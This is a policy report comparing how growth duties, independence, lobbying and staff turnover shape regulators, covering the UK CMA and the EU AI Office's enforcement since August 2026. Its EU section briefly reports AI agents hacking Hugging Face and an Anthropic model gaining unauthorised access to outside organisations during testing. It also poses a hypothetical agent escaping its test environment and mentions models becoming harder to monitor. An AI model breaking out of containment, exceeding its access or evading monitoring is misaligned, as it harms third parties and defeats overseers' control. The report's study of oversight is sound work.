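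The CMA was already trying to show that it cared about growth. On 13 January 2025 it told the government in a letter that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth, according to the law firm Willkie. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, met regulators that week to hear their ideas. Eight days after the letter, the government announced that the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, would step down less than halfway through his five-year term.

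The UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) describes the CMA chair's departure as a resignation, which the business secretary "accepted". The business secretary said he wanted regulators to supercharge the economy with "pro-business decisions". The interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* instead describes a removal. Government sources told the BBC that the CMA had not convinced ministers it was focused enough on growth, and that they wanted to send a signal while Reeves was seeking investment at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

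Reeves came close to confirming this in Davos, where she said that Bokkerink had a different strategic approach and had recognised the need to make way for someone who shared the government's mission (Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025)). In his statement, Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming vulnerable to "short term expediency or vested interests".

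The public record shows that the chair left early, that Chancellor Rachel Reeves linked his departure to a disagreement over strategy, and that ministers chose a successor to pursue growth. The claim that ministers forced him out comes from unnamed sources, though it fits what Reeves said. None of these accounts shows a minister interfering in a particular case.

In February 2026 the government made Gurr its preferred candidate for the permanent post. The committee of MPs that questioned him found him competent and independent enough for the job, but said that considering only one candidate was "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process", as openDemocracy reported. The business department rejected the criticism. Ministers were not bound by the committee's opinion and confirmed him days later.

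### What the authority did next about technology firms

In 2025 the CMA gained the power to give a technology firm "strategic market status", which allows it to impose special rules on that firm. It has used the power, though often gently. It designated Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. For the mobile platforms, it proposed to accept informal commitments instead of imposing binding requirements, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*. The unit that runs the regime shrank by 16 per cent, to 62 people, although the CMA had planned to expand it to 200.

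The decision on cloud computing, which AI developers depend on, raised the most suspicion. In July 2025 an inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating the market status of Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest providers (CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*). In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to do so for now. It accepted non-binding commitments from both firms on the fees for moving data and on making their services work together. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software but none of Amazon, as Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* reported.

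The decision may not have been due to the chair's years at Amazon or to the growth-focused steer that ministers had given the CMA in 2025. Gurr had reportedly withdrawn from any decision on whether to investigate Amazon's status. The law firm Steptoe, in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, points out that the cloud market has several large suppliers and no single monopolist, and sees the decision as part of a general move towards negotiated outcomes. That move may itself be a response to ministers, since the CMA's chief executive said the authority was pursuing competition "in service of national priorities".

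Merger figures are also hard to interpret. MPs complained that the CMA had blocked no mergers in a year, and Gurr replied that the vast majority of mergers cause no concern. At the time, independent panels decided the most serious cases, and the law kept board members out of those decisions. A new chair could influence which cases the authority opened but could not order a panel to approve a deal. The government now plans to give the board a role in these decisions to make it clearer who is accountable. This would also involve ministers' appointees more closely in the decisions.

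The CMA retreated in some respects but continued to enforce the law. In May 2026 it began its fourth strategic market status investigation, which covers Microsoft's business software, including the AI features that Microsoft is adding to its office programs (SCL's *CMA launches strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026)). In consumer cases, it imposed fines of more than £11.8 million in about six months and opened six investigations, including another into Microsoft, as Cochrane (2026) reported for the authority in *Direct consumer enforcement*. It also opposed a proposal to require ministers' approval for changes to its main guidance.

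The CMA became more accommodating towards some technology firms after ministers replaced its chair, but the replacement may not have caused the change. The CMA's letter shows that it was already moving in this direction, and it also had budget cuts and an untested legal regime to manage. Still, a chair who knows why the last one left may be more careful about opening a case that ministers would dislike, and no document would record that caution.

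### Does the duty improve decisions or weaken them?

The argument for a growth duty applies Biber's reasoning in reverse. A regulator responsible only for safety becomes too cautious because only one kind of mistake damages its record. Newspapers will name the victims if it approves a dangerous product, but the people who would have benefited from a useful product it kept off the market may never know. In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), Kingman and Vadera argue that governments add rules without much discipline because the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services, outside departments' own budgets. By one estimate they cite, the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms.

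A duty to weigh growth can also bring trade-offs into the open. When the FCA admitted that its listing rules allowed more risk, investors and MPs could argue about whether it was right. A regulator with safety as its only duty might make the same concession and call the new rules equally safe. Some attention to growth may also help an independent regulator survive. In 2025 the government decided to abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, which critics called an obstacle for small and growing businesses.

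These are good reasons to make regulators consider the harm that caution can cause, but much of that harm isn't lost economic growth. Suppose the medicines regulator delays an AI tool that reads hospital scans. In the year before May 2026, nearly 750,000 patients' scans in Britain went more than four weeks without a report, and late diagnosis kills people. A regulator whose only duty was to protect patients would already have to weigh those deaths against the tool's errors. The growth duty makes the regulator also consider the developer's sales and investment, which are harder to weigh against a patient's safety. Parliament could also require proportionate rules and published estimates of their cost without mentioning growth.

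Critics think the duty can put pressure on a regulator through its mandate while leaving it formally independent. Sustainability First's *Smarter regulation growth duty consultation* response opposed extending the duty to energy and water, warning that it could strengthen industry's interests at the expense of consumers and the environment. Water is an awkward case for the government, which now says that regulation there failed because it relied too much on companies to assess their own performance. The duty didn't cause that failure, most of which came before the duty was extended to the water regulator in 2024, but the extension came when the evidence pointed to too little enforcement.

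Some free-market critics also dislike the duty. Centre Write's *The regulatory Growth Duty is hampering growth* calls it a contradiction, because the duty requires bodies that enforce rules to make economic judgements.

A duty to "have regard" to growth is probably a modest threat to safety on its own, since the regulator can consider growth and still refuse. Critics have a stronger case against the combination Britain is building, in which ministers define growth, set goals for it, review progress twice a year and choose the chair.

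### How to tell whether a duty changed a safety decision

The best evidence of whether a growth duty changes decisions would be a regulator's files on a single decision. Survey answers cannot settle the question, because a regulator can add a paragraph on growth to every impact assessment and decide exactly as before. If the files showed that testers recommended a one-year trial, an official then raised the growth duty, and the final decision required three months with no new safety evidence, the duty very likely shortened the trial. If the testers had meanwhile found that a shorter trial would catch the same faults, the regulator might have shortened it anyway.

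Researchers could also compare many decisions. Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat came under the growth duty in May 2024, seven years after other regulators, so a study could check whether they then opened fewer cases or imposed weaker conditions than regulators whose duties had not changed. It could also compare decisions within each of the three, because the duty covers some of their powers but not their competition powers.

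Other factors would confound both comparisons. From late 2024, ministers were pressing every regulator to support growth, whatever its legal duties, which would hide some of the difference. Competition cases also differ from safety cases, and Ofcom was taking on new online safety work in the same period.

Even clear evidence that the duty to weigh growth changed regulators' decisions would not show that it made them worse. To judge that, researchers would need to compare the harm from products that regulators approved with lighter conditions to what people gained from having them sooner. Regulators could make this comparison much easier by publishing, with each major AI decision, the option they would have chosen without the duty.

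## Whether independent regulators enforce better

Supporters of a separate regulator expect it to open cases that a ministry would ignore and refuse approvals that a ministry would grant. Defenders of the joint model expect little difference, because they think good decisions come from expertise and closeness to industry. Other fields have decades of evidence on this, mostly from competition policy and banking.

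Legal independence makes people safer only if it changes how freely the regulator acts in practice, that freedom changes the regulator's decisions, and those decisions change outcomes. Hanretty and Koop (2012) describe this sequence in *Shall the law set them free?* Researchers can find a clear effect at one step and none at the next, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between their studies.

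### How researchers measure independence

The standard measure of formal independence is an index by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 European countries between 0 (no independence) and 1 (full independence). The index has five parts with equal weight. Each part contains questions about the regulator's statute, and each answer earns between 0 and 1. An imaginary British AI regulator might score as follows:

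| Part of the index | What the imaginary law provides | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term (0.6); one minister appoints (0); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post (1); one renewal allowed (0.5); the law requires the head to be independent (1) | 0.63 |
| Board | The same rules | 0.63 |
| Relations with politicians | The law states that the regulator is independent (1); it sends annual reports to government (0.67) and parliament (0.67) for information only; only a court can overturn its decisions (1) | 0.83 |
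| Money and organisation | Government grant (0); regulator and government both control the budget (0.33); regulator decides its own structure (1) and staffing (1) | 0.58 |
| Powers | It shares its regulatory powers with the government (0.25) | 0.25 |

The five averages give an overall score of 0.58. That is above the mean of 0.41 in Gilardi's sample, and between the scores of the Spanish electricity regulator (0.44) and the Swedish medicines regulator (0.69). The highest score in the sample was 0.83. About a fifth of the sample scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly.

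The index measures only independence from politicians, so the imaginary regulator's score would rise to 0.63 if a levy on AI developers replaced the government grant, even though it would then depend on those firms for its income. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, thought the existing indices had conceptual and statistical flaws, and built their own from data on 175 regulators. Their method gives more weight to rules that tend to occur together with other protective rules. In a later version for competition authorities, government funding counts towards independence and industry fees count against it, the reverse of Gilardi's scoring.

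The later version also leaves out the question of who appoints the head, because the answers had no statistical relation to the other protections. But a rule can matter a great deal without occurring alongside other rules, and Barkow considers appointments the main way presidents control agencies.

Actual independence is harder to score. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index, developed by Maggetti, that rates a regulator's independence from politicians and from firms separately. Both ratings cover how often staff move between the regulator and the other group, and how often the two are in contact. The rating for politicians also covers appointees' party ties and politicians' influence on the budget. The rating for firms also covers whether the regulator has enough money and what other work its board members do.

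When Maggetti compared 16 European regulators, their independence in law explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in their independence from politicians in practice. The Swedish competition authority was more independent in practice than in law, and the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. But the sample is small and every regulator in it was fairly independent in law, so the comparison can't show what happens when a ministry gives up control altogether. Older regulators also tended to be more independent in practice, which is discouraging for AI bodies that are two or three years old.

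How much independence governments give a regulator depends partly on what it regulates. In Gilardi's data, telecoms and electricity regulators were on average about twice as independent as those for medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi argues that governments use independence to reassure investors. A company that builds a power line, for example, wants to know that the next minister won't force its prices down. Safety regulators, including any for AI, protect people who have no investment to withhold, so governments have less reason to make these regulators independent.

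### Studies of competition authorities

The best evidence in favour of independence comes from *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018), which covers competition authorities in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. It measures their quality by the one-to-five-star ratings that a trade publication, the *Global Competition Review*, awards each year. The publication's staff survey lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and add their own judgement after conducting interviews and looking at budgets and caseloads.

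Koop and Hanretty estimated how the ratings varied with formal independence, holding constant factors such as staff numbers, the authority's legal powers and the general quality of the country's civil service. An average authority had a 20 per cent chance of earning at least four stars. Moving it into the top fifth for independence raised that chance to just over 40 per cent. Stronger legal powers helped about as much, and 100 extra staff helped less. If this holds for AI, giving AISI legal powers could matter as much as making it more independent of ministers.

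Koop and Hanretty excluded authorities inside ministries, such as the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and compared more independent agencies with less independent ones. Their result is therefore limited evidence about taking oversight out of a ministry. The ratings also reward authorities for pursuing politically sensitive cases, so the raters may partly have been scoring independence itself. There are large exceptions too. Germany's authority earned between four and five stars despite having well below average independence on paper, and Mexico's earned three with the highest independence score of all after 2013.

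Koop and Hanretty expected formal accountability to politicians, such as duties to submit plans, budgets and annual reports, to improve quality too, but it didn't. Moving an average authority into the top fifth for accountability cut its chance of four stars from 20 to 11.6 per cent, though the effect wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The reports may simply take up time, or an authority may start to anticipate what the politicians who read them want. Koop and Hanretty would still keep such duties for the sake of democratic legitimacy, but annual reports to Parliament will probably do little to keep an AI regulator performing well.

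In *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?*, Mattia Guidi found that EU competition authorities with more formal independence investigated more cases and issued more decisions. Such counts are hard to interpret because one decision against a multinational can matter more than twenty against small firms. An authority may also have fewer cartels to punish because its past decisions deterred new ones, as the OECD's *Independence of Competition Authorities* (2016) points out.

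Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, looked for economic effects of formal independence in 27 EU countries from 1993 to 2009. Unlike Koop and Hanretty, Guidi included countries with no independent authority and scored them 0 for independence. Formal independence had no significant effect on either foreign investment or consumer prices. This is only limited evidence against independence, because even an excellent competition authority influences only a small share of the transactions that determine national price levels. Together, these studies suggest that independent authorities do somewhat more and better work, but that the effect is too small to show in national statistics.

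Another possible reason for the missing effect is that legally independent regulators often aren't independent in practice. Ma (2010), in *Competition authority independence, antitrust effectiveness, and institutions*, found that effective antitrust enforcement was associated with actual independence but not with legal independence. Guidi's 2015 study measured only legal independence, so its result is consistent with Ma's finding but doesn't test it.

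Even the apparent benefits of actual independence may come from the general quality of a country's institutions. Competition Policy International describes a study by Voigt in which countries whose competition authorities had more actual independence were also more productive, but the link disappeared once Voigt accounted for the general quality of state institutions. A country with honest courts and a capable civil service will probably have both independent regulators and good enforcement, and another country could copy the regulator's statute and still lack such courts. Koop and Hanretty's result held up under a similar check, but they studied mostly rich democracies, where institutions differ less.

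Koop and Jordana's 2022 review of the wider literature found that studies of utility and financial regulators tended to show either a benefit from independence or no significant effect, according to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). This gives little support to the fear that independence makes regulation worse, but it also means a government can't assume that a new statute granting independence will improve enforcement.

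### Regulators with several tasks

If Biber is right, regulators with other duties will neglect safety. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan found that American regulators with non-regulatory tasks did perform worse on average than those that only regulated, but he doubted that splitting up the agencies would solve the problem.

Splitting an agency may not improve enforcement. Legislators may give several tasks to one agency because the tasks are hard to reconcile, and such an agency might perform badly under any structure. After a split, the two halves would also have to negotiate what one head used to decide. Carrigan's main case is the US agency that managed offshore oil leases and policed drilling safety until the Gulf of Mexico spill in 2010. Presidents and members of Congress had been pressing for more drilling for years, and a separate safety agency would have faced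 much of the same pressure.

Koop and Hanretty's data contain a small test of specialisation. Some competition authorities also handle consumer protection or regulate particular sectors. The share of staff who worked on competition made no detectable difference to the ratings. But consumer protection rarely conflicts with competition policy in the way that promoting AI can conflict with policing it. Ioannidou's study of the Federal Reserve is more relevant because the Fed's two tasks could conflict. An even better test would track an agency before and after a split and compare it with similar agencies that stayed whole.

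### Lobbying and political pressure

An agency can be independent of ministers and still give way to firms. Lambert (2017), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, studied American commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to act against those that lobbied. If 10 in every 100 comparable banks that didn't lobby faced severe action, five or six in every 100 lobbying banks would. In a summary of the same title for the Cato Institute, Lambert reports that each additional year of lobbying experience was associated with an 11.4 per cent lower probability of action.

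Banks don't choose to lobby at random, so Lambert used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between banks. Even so, lobbying might work by winning undeserved leniency or by giving regulators accurate information that a bank is sound. Lambert favours the first explanation because the lobbying banks turned out to be riskier and less profitable than the others, but concedes that it is hard to rule out some role for information.

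*Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2023) argues for the second explanation. If lobbying reduced a firm's chance of getting caught, guilty firms would lobby most, and a sensible regulator would first investigate the firms that lobbied. Lobbying can therefore work on an honest regulator only if it provides useful information.

In their model, the regulator announces in advance how hard it will investigate. Suppose it catches 30 per cent of guilty firms and wrongly punishes 3 per cent of innocent ones, and the penalty is £100 million. Breaking the rule then raises a firm's chance of punishment by 27 percentage points, at an expected cost of £27 million. A firm that would gain £10 million by breaking the rule complies, and one that would gain £40 million doesn't. In general, a firm breaks the rule when

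*g* > (1 − λ)*pT*

where *g* is its gain, *p* the chance that an investigation catches a guilty firm, λ the chance of punishing an innocent firm as a fraction of *p*, and *T* the penalty.

In this model, a firm lobbies by paying to reveal how much it would gain from a violation and how much harm the violation would do. The regulator may then scrutinize the firm less if light scrutiny is enough to deter it, if the violation would do little harm, or if nothing could deter it. The regulator spends the time it saves on firms where an investigation makes more difference.

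Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel tested this on 173 large American bank holding companies and their subsidiaries. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions only where the parent company was well governed, and with more where it was badly governed. This pattern is hard to explain if regulators simply trade leniency for favours, so some of the leniency Lambert found may have been reasonable. However, the model assumes that the regulator wants only what is best for society, which rules out capture.

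The model would also be a poor guide to regulating AI, because it assumes the regulator can only punish violations after the fact. A developer that expects to earn billions from a launch may be impossible to deter with a fine, so the model's regulator would save its effort by leaving that developer alone. A regulator that could stop a launch would have good reason to investigate that developer first.

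Legislators can put pressure on regulators too. Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, found that American mergers got more favourable antitrust reviews when the firms had links to members of Congress who oversee the antitrust agencies. An earlier version, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (2017), covers mergers from 1998 to 2010 and links firms to politicians by the location of the firms' headquarters. Among the mergers that most threatened competition, when the buyer's representative on the relevant committees was one standard deviation more senior, early clearance was 12.1 per cent more likely and reviews were about six days shorter.

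Two checks make it more likely that the politicians caused these results. When members joined or left the committees for reasons unrelated to the mergers, review outcomes changed accordingly. Representatives on equally powerful committees without antitrust authority had no detectable effect.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department share these merger reviews. The commission's members were then protected from dismissal by the president, while the Justice Department's antitrust officials were not. Comparing the two agencies would have been a good test of whether this protection works, but they don't have to disclose which of them handled a merger. The study does support Barkow's warning that legislators can still threaten an agency's budget when its members are protected from dismissal.

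### Staff who leave for industry

A body that leaves a ministry loses the ministry's staff, lawyers and political backing, and its own staff may turn to the firms they regulate for information and future jobs. Koop and Hanretty think capture is much more likely in regulators that oversee one sector than in competition authorities, which deal with the whole economy. Vickers makes a related argument, cited in the OECD paper, that an interest-rate decision affects almost everyone a little, so few people have reason to fight it, while a competition decision can cost one company a fortune. The losses from a decision to block an AI model would be at least as concentrated.

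An official who hopes to join a firm may go easy on it, or may be tough to show off skills the firm would pay for. Researchers have found both. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who left for law firms that defend clients against the commission had, on the whole, pursued their cases more intensely.

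The difference probably lies in what the future employer wants. A company applying for a patent benefits when the examiner grants it. A law firm that defends companies wants to hire people who can build a strong case. AI developers hire people who are good at finding dangerous flaws in models, so a tester who hopes for such a job has some reason to be thorough. An official who decides whether a model may go on sale is closer to the patent examiner. Limits on later employment therefore matter most for officials who make these decisions, and a government could set looser limits for testers, whom it already struggles to recruit.

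Neither study shows that independence makes this problem worse. The problem also occurs at the US patent office, which is part of the Commerce Department, so keeping a body inside a ministry doesn't prevent it.

### Cases that nobody opened

Enforcement that should have happened but didn't is hard to count, which is a problem for all this research. For example, two AI regulators might each oversee 100 launches. Under the strict regulator, ten developers skip a compulsory safety test and eight are caught, while under the lenient one, 40 skip it and 12 are caught. Anyone who ranked the regulators by penalties would put the lenient one first, because it punished more firms.

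Lambert's study has a version of this problem, because nobody knows how many violations the bank regulators overlooked. Mehta and colleagues largely avoid it because American law requires firms to notify the authorities of every merger above a certain size, so the researchers could see the mergers that regulators allowed as well as those they challenged. Some selection remains, because the study leaves out mergers that firms abandoned before the review ended, and no one can observe the deals that firms never proposed because they expected a refusal.

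A government could give researchers the same advantage in AI by requiring developers to notify the regulator before releasing any model above a set size, and requiring the regulator to record its decisions and reasons. Researchers would then have a full list of cases, including those in which the regulator did nothing. Outside experts could retest a random sample of the models it let through. If they kept finding serious flaws in models from developers the government had backed, but few in the rest, that would be strong evidence of bias.

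### What carries over to a handful of developers

The merger study is probably the best guide to AI, because each review was a single decision about named firms with a lot at stake, and most of an AI regulator's decisions would be of that kind. Lambert's finding is harder to apply because it depends on comparing banks that lobby with banks that don't, and the largest AI developers all lobby. Lobbying might weaken enforcement against all of them equally, in which case comparing them would not reveal the effect. Lobbying pressure could also grow as the industry consolidates. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* describes preliminary evidence, from a working paper by Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, of a positive association between mergers and lobbying.

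The benefits researchers have found in utilities apply least well to AI. They depend partly on convincing investors that the rules will stay the same, and AI developers have invested enormous sums without any such promise. The finding that independence on paper often differs from independence in practice should apply almost anywhere. It may apply more strongly to AI, where a few developers hold most of the technical knowledge and can offer a regulator's staff far higher salaries.

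A field this small will also never produce the hundreds of observations these studies used. If a regulator rules on ten major models a year and blocks one, a captured regulator and a good one may differ in only a single decision. Researchers will have to rely on the files behind individual decisions, as they would in judging a growth duty, so the law would have to make the regulator keep those files and let outsiders see them.

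## Whether promotion bends enforcement at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can investigate the world's largest AI developers, and it is also responsible for helping AI spread in Europe. If promotion distorts enforcement anywhere, the effect should be visible at the Office. But the Office has had its full powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there are few decisions to examine yet.

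### One office with two jobs

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* requires the Office to help enforce the AI Act, for instance by testing general-purpose models and investigating possible breaches. The Office must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. The decision has no rule for conflicts between these aims, and it does not require different people to pursue them.

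The Office is legally part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and works under that department's annual plan. Its operating money comes from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, which exists to spread digital technology. Officials therefore draw on the same fund to commission tests of dangerous models and to help start-ups.

The Office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Two do most of the oversight. AI Safety looks for serious risks in the most capable models, while Regulation and Compliance contributes to investigations and penalties, as EUbusiness reported when the Office opened. The other four mainly promote AI, and they cover research and robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for the public good.

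Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit. Some of the other 100 also work on oversight, in the Regulation and Compliance unit. If those 100 are spread evenly across the remaining units, Regulation and Compliance has about 20 people, and about 60 of the 140 work on oversight.

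The money is split much less evenly between promotion and oversight. In 2025 the Commission announced that it would raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, which are giant data centres for training advanced models. It put EU and national spending on supercomputers and the smaller AI factories built around them at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. For oversight, it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing models for dangerous abilities. As in South Korea, the comparison exaggerates the neglect of safety, here partly because much of the gigafactory money is supposed to come from private investors. A separate EU body for supercomputing runs the AI factories, so these sums are better evidence of the Commission's priorities than of the Office's.

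The Office's staff investigate and help prepare decisions, but the Office cannot fine anyone. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission opens proceedings and adopts fines. In principle, all 27 commissioners decide together, including those responsible for trade and industry. Virkkunen is responsible both for the department that prepares the case and for that department's promotion of AI. Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, has the same double role. A biographical page, *Lucilla Sioli*, lists the AI Act among the director's responsibilities, alongside the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, two of the EU's main programmes for AI growth and adoption.

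A tester who wants to stop a model and an official who wants to spread it work in separate units of the AI Office but report to the same director, department and commissioner. The Office is therefore closer to an ordinary unit in a ministry that promotes AI than to a body that separates its functions internally, as the European Central Bank does.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert to test a model, it must check whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or money with a developer, and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. But it has no comparable rule to separate testers from the Office's own promotion staff.

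### The near-agency that Parliament wanted

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a different design, in which the AI Office would have been an independent EU body with its own legal personality, able to sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It would have been less than a full agency because it would mostly have coordinated national authorities. According to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, had argued vehemently for a European agency or office.

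The plan was dropped during negotiations with national governments. hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which summarises a Euractiv report, describes the result as a scaled-down body inside the Commission with its own budget line. In January 2024, the office's degree of autonomy was still a sensitive subject within the Commission.

Bruegel notes that governments have generally been more reluctant than Parliament to create independent enforcement agencies. There was also little time to set one up, since negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 and its rules on general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025. By comparison, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority needs about four years from its creation to become fully operational. The Commission could redeploy officials it already had, and its decision took effect within a month. These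 reasons are enough to explain why the Commission was given enforcement, even if no negotiator wanted to go easy on AI firms.

### The code of practice

The Office's first big task was the code of practice of July 2025, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, with about a thousand participants. Campaigners complained that the largest developers had privileged access to the drafters. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected when a draft made assessing some risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, largely voluntary. The American government and several developers thought the code too strict, and Meta refused to sign it.

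Complaints that industry shaped the code are what we might expect if the Office favoured promotion, but there are other possible explanations. Drafters have to consult developers anyway, because developers know most about their models. American pressure could also have weakened the text, and the Office was short of senior staff. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit had no head from June 2024 until December 2025, which covers the whole drafting period. The Office also still had no lead scientific adviser.

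In early July 2025, dozens of European chief executives, including the head of Mistral, France's leading AI developer, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. The refusal counts against the suspicion that a wish to help European AI controlled the Commission's decisions, because the Commission could easily have given way.

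### The Digital Omnibus

Four months later the Commission did propose a delay, though for different rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit, and 12 months for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first of those duties would have applied. It rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans.

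Promotion clearly played a part in the Omnibus. The Office lists it among its initiatives for promoting AI, together with the Apply AI Strategy, and describes the aim as rules that are clear, simple and "innovation-friendly". Bruegel says the Office also helps shape the Commission's AI proposals, so the people who enforce the law help to rewrite it. Still, this was a change to the rules, not lenient enforcement of them. The Commission proposed it openly, and Parliament and the national governments agreed.

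Another good reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to specify how companies should comply were late. It is hard to enforce a duty when nobody has settled what compliance requires, so an office with no interest in promotion might have proposed the same delay.

Late standards and a wish to help European industry explain the delay about equally well, and both explain it better than American trade pressure does. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the United States was demanding concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. But the Omnibus eased obligations that fall on European banks and machine makers as much as on American firms. It did not delay the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which mostly affect American developers. If the Commission had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would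 have delayed that power and left the other obligations in place.

The Omnibus also expanded the Office's role in both promotion and enforcement. According to the legal site netlaw.bg, the Office gained sole authority over certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities keep most other systems. The Office can also set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it polices. Officials who spend a year helping a company through the sandbox may later have to decide whether that company broke the law, and so far nothing requires the Office to give that decision to someone else.

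### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office had sent its first requests for information by 9 October, when Virkkunen said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

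That subject had become urgent over the summer. Besides the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

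In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

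Four months without a fine is not slow by the Commission's standards, and it is almost no evidence either way about whether the Office is lenient. The Commission took its first decision against a platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025, more than two years after it could enforce that law. The Office also rejected the companies' first, voluntary answers, which a lenient regulator could easily have accepted.

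But the case is a poor test of whether promotion bends enforcement, because both companies are American. The Commission's promotion programmes are meant to build up European AI, and a fine on OpenAI would do little harm to that goal and might even help Mistral. Bruegel worries about the opposite error, in which the Commission uses its powers unfairly against foreign competitors. It found that the words "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on digital policy about four times a year from 2000 to 2019, and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. The count is a crude measure of protectionism, because it covers the Commission's language and not its decisions in cases. But it does show why toughness towards American firms isn't enough to prove that the Office is unbiased.

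A case involving a European developer would be a better test. Suppose the Commission announced a gigafactory that Mistral would use, and a few weeks later an agent built by Mistral escaped its test environment and broke into a hospital's network. If the Office asked Mistral the same questions as quickly as it asked OpenAI, that would be real evidence that promotion does not interfere with enforcement. The Office has not yet faced such a case in public.

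There is little sign so far that trade pressure has made the Commission gentler with OpenAI and Anthropic, although it would be expected to. The pressure may also have eased. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and that EU leaders hoped the result would make a global agreement on AI more likely.

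If the Commission drops the case, the most likely reason is a gap in the law. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act reaches that far. A weak legal basis would be a good reason to drop the case, but it could also be a pretext, so outsiders would need to see the Commission's reasoning.

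Whether outsiders could see promotion influencing enforcement depends on when the Commission drops a case. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to close proceedings it has opened, but the procedural rules require no decision if it never opens them. Even a company under investigation has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, so a promotion unit's note asking for leniency could easily stay hidden. Opening a doubtful case and then closing it would leave better evidence than dropping it before proceedings begin.

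The Commission can do more than question developers. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to support the whole range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. With some 40 people in its safety unit, the Office would struggle to check many developers at once, so outsiders could mistake a staff shortage for unwillingness to enforce the law.

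### What the Scientific Panel can force

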